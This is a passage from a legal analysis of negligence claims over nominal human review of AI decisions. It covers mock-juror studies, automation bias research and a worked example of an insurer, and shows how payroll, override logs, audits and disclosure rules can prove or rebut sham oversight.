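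The lack of experiments does not weaken every claim. If an operator noticed an error but a manager had forbidden changes, the operator's testimony can prove that the ban was why the error went uncorrected. Experiments would be more useful where staff had stopped looking for errors because reporting them only caused trouble. The operator then would not have noticed the error, so the claimant would have to show that a colleague who was free to act on errors would have noticed it.

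### Whom mock jurors blame

Juries decide many American negligence cases, so lawyers also want to know how lay people assign blame when a doctor and an AI are both involved. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mainly at Brown University, have tested this with hypothetical malpractice cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five versions, one without AI and four with different information about the AI.

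Participants blamed a radiologist who missed an abnormality less when the AI had also missed it than when the AI had found it, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. They also blamed the radiologist less when told how often the AI made mistakes. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues that such attitudes discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI, because a mistaken disagreement will count against them in court. Legal liability can therefore penalise disagreement even if a hospital's managers do not.

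In the team's follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in March 2026, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. Some were told that the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and others that the radiologist read it twice, first without the AI and then with it. In the first group, 74.7 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 per cent in the second.

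In the experiment, both radiologists reached the same wrong conclusion after the same warning, and the patient suffered the same injury. The workflow differed, and in practice the hospital may choose the workflow. A hospital that leaves time for only one reading may therefore expose its radiologists to more blame. Jurors judged only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, so the experiment could not test whether they would transfer that blame to the hospital. They also did not deliberate with each other. AJMC (2026) notes that a double reading may not reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

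In the second study in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), about 600 people, mostly in Britain and the United States, read about a medical mistake. The mistake involved an AI alone, a doctor alone, or one of three forms of collaboration between them, with the doctor most involved in the "interactive" form. Participants then rated the hospital's responsibility and how likely they would be to take legal action. Higher numbers mean more blame or a greater likelihood of suing.

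| Who made the decision | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 4.64 |
| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 4.34 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.09 |
| Doctor alone | 4.82 | 3.72 |

Only interactive collaboration between doctor and AI significantly reduced blame compared with AI alone, bringing it to about the level for a doctor alone. Its effect on willingness to sue was less certain. The Institute of Metabolic Science at Cambridge, where some of the researchers work, explains that people reacted less negatively when doctors seemed to be actively working with the AI than when they simply relied on it. A hospital that adds a nominal reviewer may therefore gain little protection from public anger.

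Both sides can use these studies. A claimant suing the hospital should explain to the jury how little the doctor could do, or the jury may treat the missed finding as the doctor's personal failure. A deployer that gave its staff time to make an independent judgement has good reason to tell the jury so, even if the staff made a mistake. The studies matter less in England, where judges decide almost all negligence claims without a jury.

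### From the laboratory to months of quotas

The experiments lasted minutes or hours, and the automation was often wrong in a large share of cases. In the Pakistani trial, half the recommendations given to one group were wrong. An operator at work may see a hundred correct outputs for every wrong one, and so may be less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Laboratory results may therefore understate how often tired staff miss rare errors. This helps claimants on foreseeability, but it also supports the deployer's argument that more training would have achieved little.

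Low stakes increase the automation bias that experiments find. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. The bias was much weaker in studies that gave real experts tasks from their own work, and all four studies that found none were of this kind. Many of the others used online workers who earn more by finishing tasks quickly and have no stake in the answer. A deployer could argue that these studies are weak evidence of how its professional staff behave. That argument is more convincing for a consultant radiologist than for a claims handler with a daily quota, who has much the same incentive to hurry as the online workers.

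Deployers can also cite evidence that human review sometimes makes decisions worse. Medical Economics reports research in which accuracy fell when a person was added to check an AI that already outperformed people. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. Such averages support a deployer that spends little on reviewing a very accurate system, but they are little help in judging an obvious mistake in one file.

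Wrong advice can also make people perform worse than they would alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the level without AI. A patient could use this to argue that the doctor would have made the right diagnosis without the tool. The patient would also have to prove that the hospital was careless to introduce it, which is difficult if the tool improves accuracy overall. The same review notes that showing the AI's reasons does not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong answers, so a deployer cannot assume that explanations make up for a lack of time.

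No experiment can establish what happened in an individual case. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that one decision rarely reveals automation bias, and that re-creating workplace conditions to test for it would usually cost too much. They think expert testimony about the conditions of oversight is more practical. An expert could compare the operator's training and time per case with those in the studies, but the comparison has to be close. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the US Supreme Court held that judges may exclude an expert's opinion if the gap between the research and the conclusion is too great. An expert who relies on a two-hour simulation with doctors to explain a clerk's mistake after six months of working under quotas would need detailed evidence of how that clerk worked.

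## Proving sham oversight from operating records

The best evidence of how operators worked usually comes from the deployer's own records, such as payroll, case counts, software logs, training files and managers' messages. Each can mislead when read alone, so a claimant has to combine them.

Suppose an insurer's software issues 10,000 refusals a month, of which 400 (4 per cent) are wrong. Four operators, each working 150 hours a month, check the refusals before they go out, which allows 3.6 minutes per refusal. A careful review takes 10 minutes and would catch 60 per cent of the errors, or 240 a month. The logs contain only 10 overrides, all of them correct, so 390 people receive a wrong refusal.

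In a real lawsuit, the records would give the operators' hours, the number of refusals and the number of overrides. The claimant would have to prove how many refusals were wrong and how many of those errors a careful review would have caught.

### Caseload and time per case

Carefully reviewing 10,000 refusals a month takes 100,000 minutes. Each operator has 9,000 minutes a month, so the insurer needs about 11 operators, but it employs four. This is strong evidence because it relies on payroll and case counts, which the insurer keeps for other purposes and can hardly dispute. The four operators have at most 3.6 minutes for each refusal, and meetings and breaks reduce that time. The insurer could have closed the gap without hiring anyone by limiting refusals to the 3,600 a month that four operators can review carefully.

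An average review time can hide a sensible division of effort. Operators might spend two minutes on each of 9,000 simple refusals and 18 minutes on each of the other 1,000, which also averages 3.6 minutes. If most of the errors are among those 1,000, the short average is weak evidence of sham oversight. A claimant should therefore ask for the time spent on every case and for any instructions on which cases deserved more.

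Software logs usually measure how long a file was open on one screen. They overstate the work if an operator left the file open over lunch, and understate it if someone prepared the case elsewhere. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examined approvals of computer code at a financial technology start-up, where the platform recorded only that someone had approved a change. One engineer described having an AI agent read the code first, then checking its findings against other evidence before deciding. Only two engineers answered the study's questions, but the example shows why a claimant who relies on a figure like the 1.2 seconds alleged against Cigna should find out what work was done before the approval was recorded.

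A deployer that relies on earlier preparation should be able to prove that it took place. If colleagues had spent six minutes preparing each of the insurer's files, the work would have taken 1,000 hours a month and would appear in payroll records. If software did the preparation, the operator may have checked only what the software found and missed what it didn't find.

Response times do not measure how long anyone spent reviewing a request. KFF, an American health policy organisation, reports in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) that large insurers typically took about a day to decide whether to approve treatment in advance, but a request can wait in a queue for most of that day.

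### What an override rate can show

An override rate depends on the software's accuracy as well as the operators' care. If e is the share of refusals that are wrong, q the share of those errors that operators catch, and f the share of correct refusals they wrongly overturn, then

override rate = eq + (1 − e)f.

Every override at the insurer was correct, so the override rate of 0.1 per cent equals the software's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that operators catch. The software could be wrong 4 per cent of the time with operators catching one error in forty, or wrong 0.1 per cent of the time with operators catching every error. The override log is consistent with both, so distinguishing between them requires separate evidence of the error rate.

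*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high override rate can also mislead. If the insurer's operators overturned 400 refusals at random, their override rate would match the software's error rate, but on average they would correct 16 errors and reverse 384 sound decisions. The paper recommends reading individual cases alongside the statistics.

An operator who overrides nothing in a small number of files may still be reviewing them, even if the machine is known to make errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that an operator who never overrides such a machine is not reviewing. A careful operator at the insurer would override about 2.4 per cent of refusals, and would have roughly a 9 per cent chance of finding nothing to change in 100 files. But each operator handles 2,500 files a month and should override about 60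 of them, so bad luck cannot explain a total of 10 overrides for the whole team.

The accuracy of those 10 overrides is also informative. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to justify intervening. Someone who intervenes readily will catch more errors but also raise some false alarms. Operators whose 10 overrides were all correct may have intervened only when they were certain, perhaps because a manager questioned every change. Or they may have had time to notice only the most glaring errors. Their testimony could help a court decide between these explanations.

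Some apparent overrides do not change the decision. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording how people and AI agents work together, separates edits that only improve how a decision is worded from edits that replace it with a different one. If a deployer counts spelling corrections in refusal letters as overrides, its operators will look more independent than they are.

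Trends over time raise the same difficulty. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing AI-written code approved more of it as they gained experience, and their average comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The paper interprets this as declining effort, but better code would also attract more approvals and fewer comments. To rule that out, an expert would have to measure whether errors in the approved code had become rarer.

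### Training logs, quotas and discipline

A training log can prove that an operator received no training, but a complete log is weaker evidence that the operator was competent, because it normally records attendance and not ability. Bauer calls such procedural evidence a poor proxy for the ability to override a system. A claimant should compare the course materials with the errors the software actually makes, and ask whether anyone tested the operators afterwards. If an insurer's software often confuses two policy numbers and the course never covered that error, a record of full attendance does little to help the insurer.

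Quotas can show that management chose the pace. To clear 10,000 refusals, each of the four operators must finish about 125 in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, whereas careful review would allow 45. If a manager's email set a target of 125, it would be hard to argue that the operators chose to hurry. The lack of a written target proves little if managers rank staff by how many files they close. Gaube and colleagues identify productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI output as a threat to oversight.

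Disciplinary records also need careful reading, because a deployer may legitimately discipline an operator who overturns sound decisions without reading the file. The claimant therefore has to check whether the overrides were right. If the insurer had reprimanded an operator for any of the 10 correct overrides, that would be powerful evidence that the operators lacked real authority. But a clean disciplinary record may mean only that nobody dared to disagree. Pay and performance reviews, which the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose, can reveal pressure that never led to formal discipline. A sudden fall in everyone's overrides after one colleague was reprimanded would be especially strong evidence of such pressure.

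### Measuring errors with fresh reviews and planted cases

To estimate the software's error rate, an expert can draw a random sample of past refusals and have qualified people decide them again. The US health department's Office of Inspector General did this for private Medicare plans in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It sampled 250 refusals of advance approval from 15 large insurers in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and doctors examined the medical records in some. The office estimated that 13 per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In some cases the insurer had said the documents were insufficient when the file already contained enough to support approval.

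If an expert re-reviewed 500 of the invented insurer's refusals and found 20 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 4 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2.6 to 6.1 per cent. The sample has to include refusals the operators approved, because those contain the errors they missed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that deployers themselves audit a sample of cases where operators agreed with the system, to check for rubber-stamping.

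A deployer can use the same method to defend light review. According to *Counting the Bandages* (2026), if skipping review is acceptable below an error rate q†, the deployer needs about 3/q† error-free audits to justify skipping it. An insurer that wanted to show an error rate below 0.7 per cent would need about 430 audited files without an error. The paper's software drafted 140 briefs without a mistake, which put its error rate below about 2.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The paper acknowledges that this count overstates the evidence because the briefs came from only 20 sets of documents. Auditing several hundred refusals of one simple kind would likewise provide little evidence about difficult ones.

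A fresh review measures the software's errors, but not how many of them a hurried or a careful operator would catch. To measure that, a deployer or an expert can plant wrong refusals in the queue, with safeguards so that none reaches a real customer. If the insurer's operators catch 3 of 100 planted errors at their usual pace, and 60 of 100 similar errors with 10 minutes per file, the difference is direct evidence of how many errors they miss for lack of time.

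Planted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones. They are also more common in tests, as in laboratory experiments, than errors are at work, so a test may exaggerate how well either group would perform. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for tools missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

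Records of which documents an operator opened can supplement these tests. In an experiment reported in *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers corrected a wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it. In all 16 reviews where they missed the error, they had never looked at such a line. According to the paper, these results do not show how people search when errors are rare. But if the insurer's operators never opened the document that would have exposed a mistake, the claimant does not have to argue that 3.6 minutes was too short to understand it.

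### Reversals on appeal

Deployers often publish the results of appeals, but these do not show how often the original decisions were wrong. KFF reports that in 2025 large private Medicare insurers reversed 67 per cent of the refusals of advance approval that people appealed. People with strong cases or helpful doctors are probably more likely to appeal. Some also win because they supply a document that was missing the first time, in which case the original reviewer may have made no mistake.

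Suppose that 80 of the insurer's 390 wrongly refused customers appeal and win, while 40 rightly refused customers appeal and lose. The reversal rate is 67 per cent, although only about 4 per cent of the refusals were wrong. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that people appealed 11.5 per cent of refusals that year and won at least partly in 80.7 per cent of those appeals. Insurers therefore fully or partly reversed about 9 per cent of all refusals on appeal, but the figures do not show how many of the other refusals were wrong.

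A small number of appeals does not prove that decisions are accurate. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that people may not know the procedure or may fear the consequences of complaining. Percentages are also hard to interpret without counts. KFF notes that an insurer reporting that it approved none of its appeals does not have to say whether it received any.

Appeals are more useful for showing what the deployer knew. If dozens of successful appeals a month exposed the same mistake and nobody told the operators to look for it, the insurer could hardly call later mistakes of that kind unforeseeable.

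### Breach and causation in the example

Assume that each wrong refusal costs the customer $2,000, that negligence law compensates this kind of loss, and that an operator's time costs $1 a minute. Careful review takes 6.4 extra minutes, or $6.40 per case. It would reduce the wrong refusals that reach customers from 390 to 160 in 10,000, or from 3.9 to 1.6 per cent. Hand's formula then gives

$6.40 < (0.039 − 0.016) × $2,000 = $46.

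The insurer saves $64,000 a month on staff while its customers lose $460,000 that careful review would have prevented, so on these figures it has breached its duty.

A careful review would have caught 230 of the 390 errors that the operators missed, or 59 per cent. Each of the 390 customers can therefore show that a careful review would probably have prevented their wrong refusal, although 160 of them would have been wrongly refused anyway and nobody can tell which.

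If careful review catches 40 per cent of errors, it finds 160, which is 150 more than the operators found. Those 150 are 38 per cent of the errors the operators missed, so no customer can prove causation from the averages. The shortage of staff nevertheless caused 150 wrong refusals a month. The insurer has still breached its duty, because careful review would avoid a loss of $30 per case.

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the amount the insurer owes can differ widely from the loss its breach caused. If everyone sues and careful operators would catch 60 per cent of the errors, the insurer owes $780,000 for a breach that caused $460,000 of loss. At a 40 per cent catch rate, it owes nothing for a breach that caused $300,000 of loss. The result changes when the catch rate passes 51.25 per cent, so the experts would argue hardest about whether careful operators catch slightly more or less than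 half of the errors. If operators caught 60 of 100 planted errors in a test, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, but a court could still accept 60 per cent as the best estimate.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Extra cost per case | Loss avoided per case | Share of missed errors that careful review would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $6.40 | $46.00 | 59% |
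| Careful review catches 40% of errors | $6.40 | $30.00 | 38% |
| Only 0.6% of refusals are wrong | $6.40 | $5.20 | 52% |
| A wrong refusal costs $200 | $6.40 | $4.60 | 59% |
| Careful review takes 20 minutes | $16.40 | $46.00 | 59% |

The insurer's best defence is to dispute the error rate or the size of the loss, because either can defeat the claim on breach. With the other figures unchanged, careful review stops being worth its cost when fewer than 0.7 per cent of refusals are wrong, or when each wrong refusal costs the customer less than about $280. Doubling the time needed for a careful review barely helps the insurer.

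Its expert could add that careful operators also make mistakes. If they wrongly overturned 1 per cent of the 9,600 correct refusals and each mistake cost the insurer $2,000, the cost of careful review would rise by $19.20 per case, to $25.60, which is still well below $46.

The claimant's expert might propose a cheaper precaution. Suppose 300 of the 400 errors are among the 3,600 refusals about which the software is least confident. The existing operators could review only those refusals, at 10 minutes each, and catch 180 errors without any extra staff. A cheaper precaution makes breach easier to prove, but customers whose errors were outside the 3,600 refusals could not show that it would have helped them.

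Either side can still override these averages with evidence about an individual file. Even at a 60 per cent catch rate, for example, the insurer could defeat a claim by showing that the particular error was too subtle to find in 10 minutes.

### How claimants obtain the records

American claimants usually obtain internal records through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence, after their claim survives a motion to dismiss. English courts can order disclosure before a lawsuit begins if it would help to resolve the dispute fairly or save costs. In both countries, a claimant can also ask a court to order disclosure from a developer that hosts the logs. It is harder to object that a request is disproportionate when it covers hours, case counts and overrides in specified months than when it covers everything about the system.

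Europeans can use data protection law to seek evidence without a lawsuit. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a woman was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she could ask for an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). This right concerns how the system used her data, so the explanation would not normally reveal how many operators a company employed.

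The Court's decision in *Pankki S* (2023) may be more useful for exposing sham oversight. A customer of a Finnish bank wanted to know who had looked at his data. The Court held that people can learn when and why an organisation's staff consulted their data, though usually not which employees did. Someone refused by the invented insurer could use this right to find out whether anyone had opened the file before the refusal. Public bodies may also have to release staffing figures and override totals under freedom of information laws.

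Claimants should act quickly because a deployer could lawfully delete its logs long before they sue, unless another law requires it to keep them or someone has warned it of a lawsuit. Once it applies, Article 26(6) of the EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, according to the European Commission. A negligence claimant in England usually has three years to sue for personal injury and six for other losses.

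### When the logs are missing

English courts can draw an inference against a party whose failure to keep records has hampered the other side. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a shipping company had breached its duty to measure noise on its vessels. The Court of Appeal said a court should judge the claimant's evidence about the noise "benevolently" and the company's critically. If the insurer had broken a duty to record review times, a court could similarly prefer an operator's account of clearing 125 files a day to a manager's general assurance that staff had enough time.

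The Court of Appeal's decision in *Alexander Johnstone -v- Fawcett's Garage* (2025) shows the limits of this approach. Elaine Johnstone had worked in an office near a garage workshop and died of mesothelioma. Her husband argued that, because the garage had no records of asbestos in the air, the judge should have accepted his expert's higher estimate of her exposure, but the court disagreed. According to the extracts in Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving things 260* (2025), the duty to keep records covered only about the last fifth of her employment, and the garage would probably have been free to destroy them decades before the trial. The records would also have been of air in the workshop, so the experts would still have had to dispute how much less asbestos had reached the office.

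Missing review times can similarly support only a finding that the reviews were hurried, because they would have shown how long operators spent on each file but not what a careful operator would have found. The claimant would still have to prove the 60 per cent catch rate. *Keefe* also depended on a duty to measure, so the claimant has a weaker argument for an inference where no law required the deployer to log review times.

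American federal courts apply a stricter test to lost electronic records. Under Rule 37(e), reproduced by IAALS (2016), a judge may presume that lost information was unfavourable only if the party responsible intended to deprive its opponent of it. Allman (2024) explains in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement* that the rule was meant to provide a uniform standard. If the party was only careless but the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The rule covers records that a party should have preserved for litigation and does not require anyone to create them.

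Courts were sometimes more generous to claimants before Rule 37(e) took its current form in 2015. In *Byrnie v. Town of Cromwell* (2001), a federal appeals court held that an employer's breach of a record-keeping regulation could justify an adverse inference in a discrimination case (Public Personnel Law's *Destruction of records that may be relevant in pending litigation* (2011)). A claimant seeking that inference from lost electronic logs would now also have to satisfy Rule 37(e).

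A representative study can sometimes substitute for records that were never kept. In the US Supreme Court case *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), workers at a pork plant sought overtime pay for putting on and taking off protective gear, but Tyson had not recorded how long this took. The workers' expert analysed 744 video observations and calculated averages of 18 to 21.25 minutes a day, depending on the department. The Court let more than 3,000 workers rely on the study because each of them could have used it in an individual claim.

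An expert could likewise time a sample of reviews to show how long the insurer's operators normally spent. But *Tyson* concerned a wage law that required employers to keep records, and the Court stressed that the employees did similar work in the same plant under the same pay policy. Although review time may be uniform across an insurer's cases, the chance that careful review would have changed the decision varies from case to case, so the study would help more with proving breach than causation.

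### Records of effective oversight

A deployer with effective oversight should be able to produce a staffing calculation made before the system's launch and based on how long a careful review takes. It should also have evidence of who could change a decision and what happened when someone tried. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* asks for a named reviewer, the reviewer's decision-making authority, the events that should trigger intervention and a route for escalation, and warns that an organisation chart is not enough. Naming more people does not always improve oversight. When Gaube and colleagues tried out their template for documenting oversight on a hiring system, they found a risk that each of its two designated overseers would leave responsibility to the other.

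For individual cases, the most persuasive record is the operator's judgement, entered before the software shows its recommendation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests tracking how often operators do this and how often they then disagree with the recommendation. If an operator changes the result, the CHAP proposal would preserve the original and changed results, the reviewer's name, the reason and the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring reasons for agreement too, which would give the insurer evidence about the 9,990 refusals its operators left unchanged.

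Records made at the time are more credible than explanations written for a lawsuit. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill describes asking Colorado in October 2026 to require such records as proof of what human decision-makers considered. The records would also help a deployer rebut Colorado's presumption that a score influenced the decision.

Written reasons can become a formality too. Thousands of identical "agree with assessment" notes would suggest that operators were pasting text. A useful note also takes time to write. If it took one minute, it would use more than a quarter of the 3.6 minutes the insurer allows for each refusal, so requiring notes without adding staff would leave operators even less time to read the file.
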